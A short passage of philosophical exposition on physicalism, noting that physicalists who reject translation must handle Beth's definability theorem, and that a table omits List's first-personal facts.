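Physicalists who accept determination but reject translation altogether also have to deal with Beth's theorem, either by restricting the situations they consider or by allowing definitions too long for anyone to use. The table does not cover List's first-personal facts, because he thinks even a complete description of everyone's experiences would leave them out.
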